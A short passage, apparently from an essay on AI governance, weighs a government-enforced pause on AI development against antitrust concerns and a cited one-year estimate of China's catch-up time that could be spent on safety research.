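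A law would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the government would set and enforce the limits. But an American law would not bind Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped improving their models. American companies could use that year for safety research, but then they would have to reach an agreement with China or speed up again to stay ahead.
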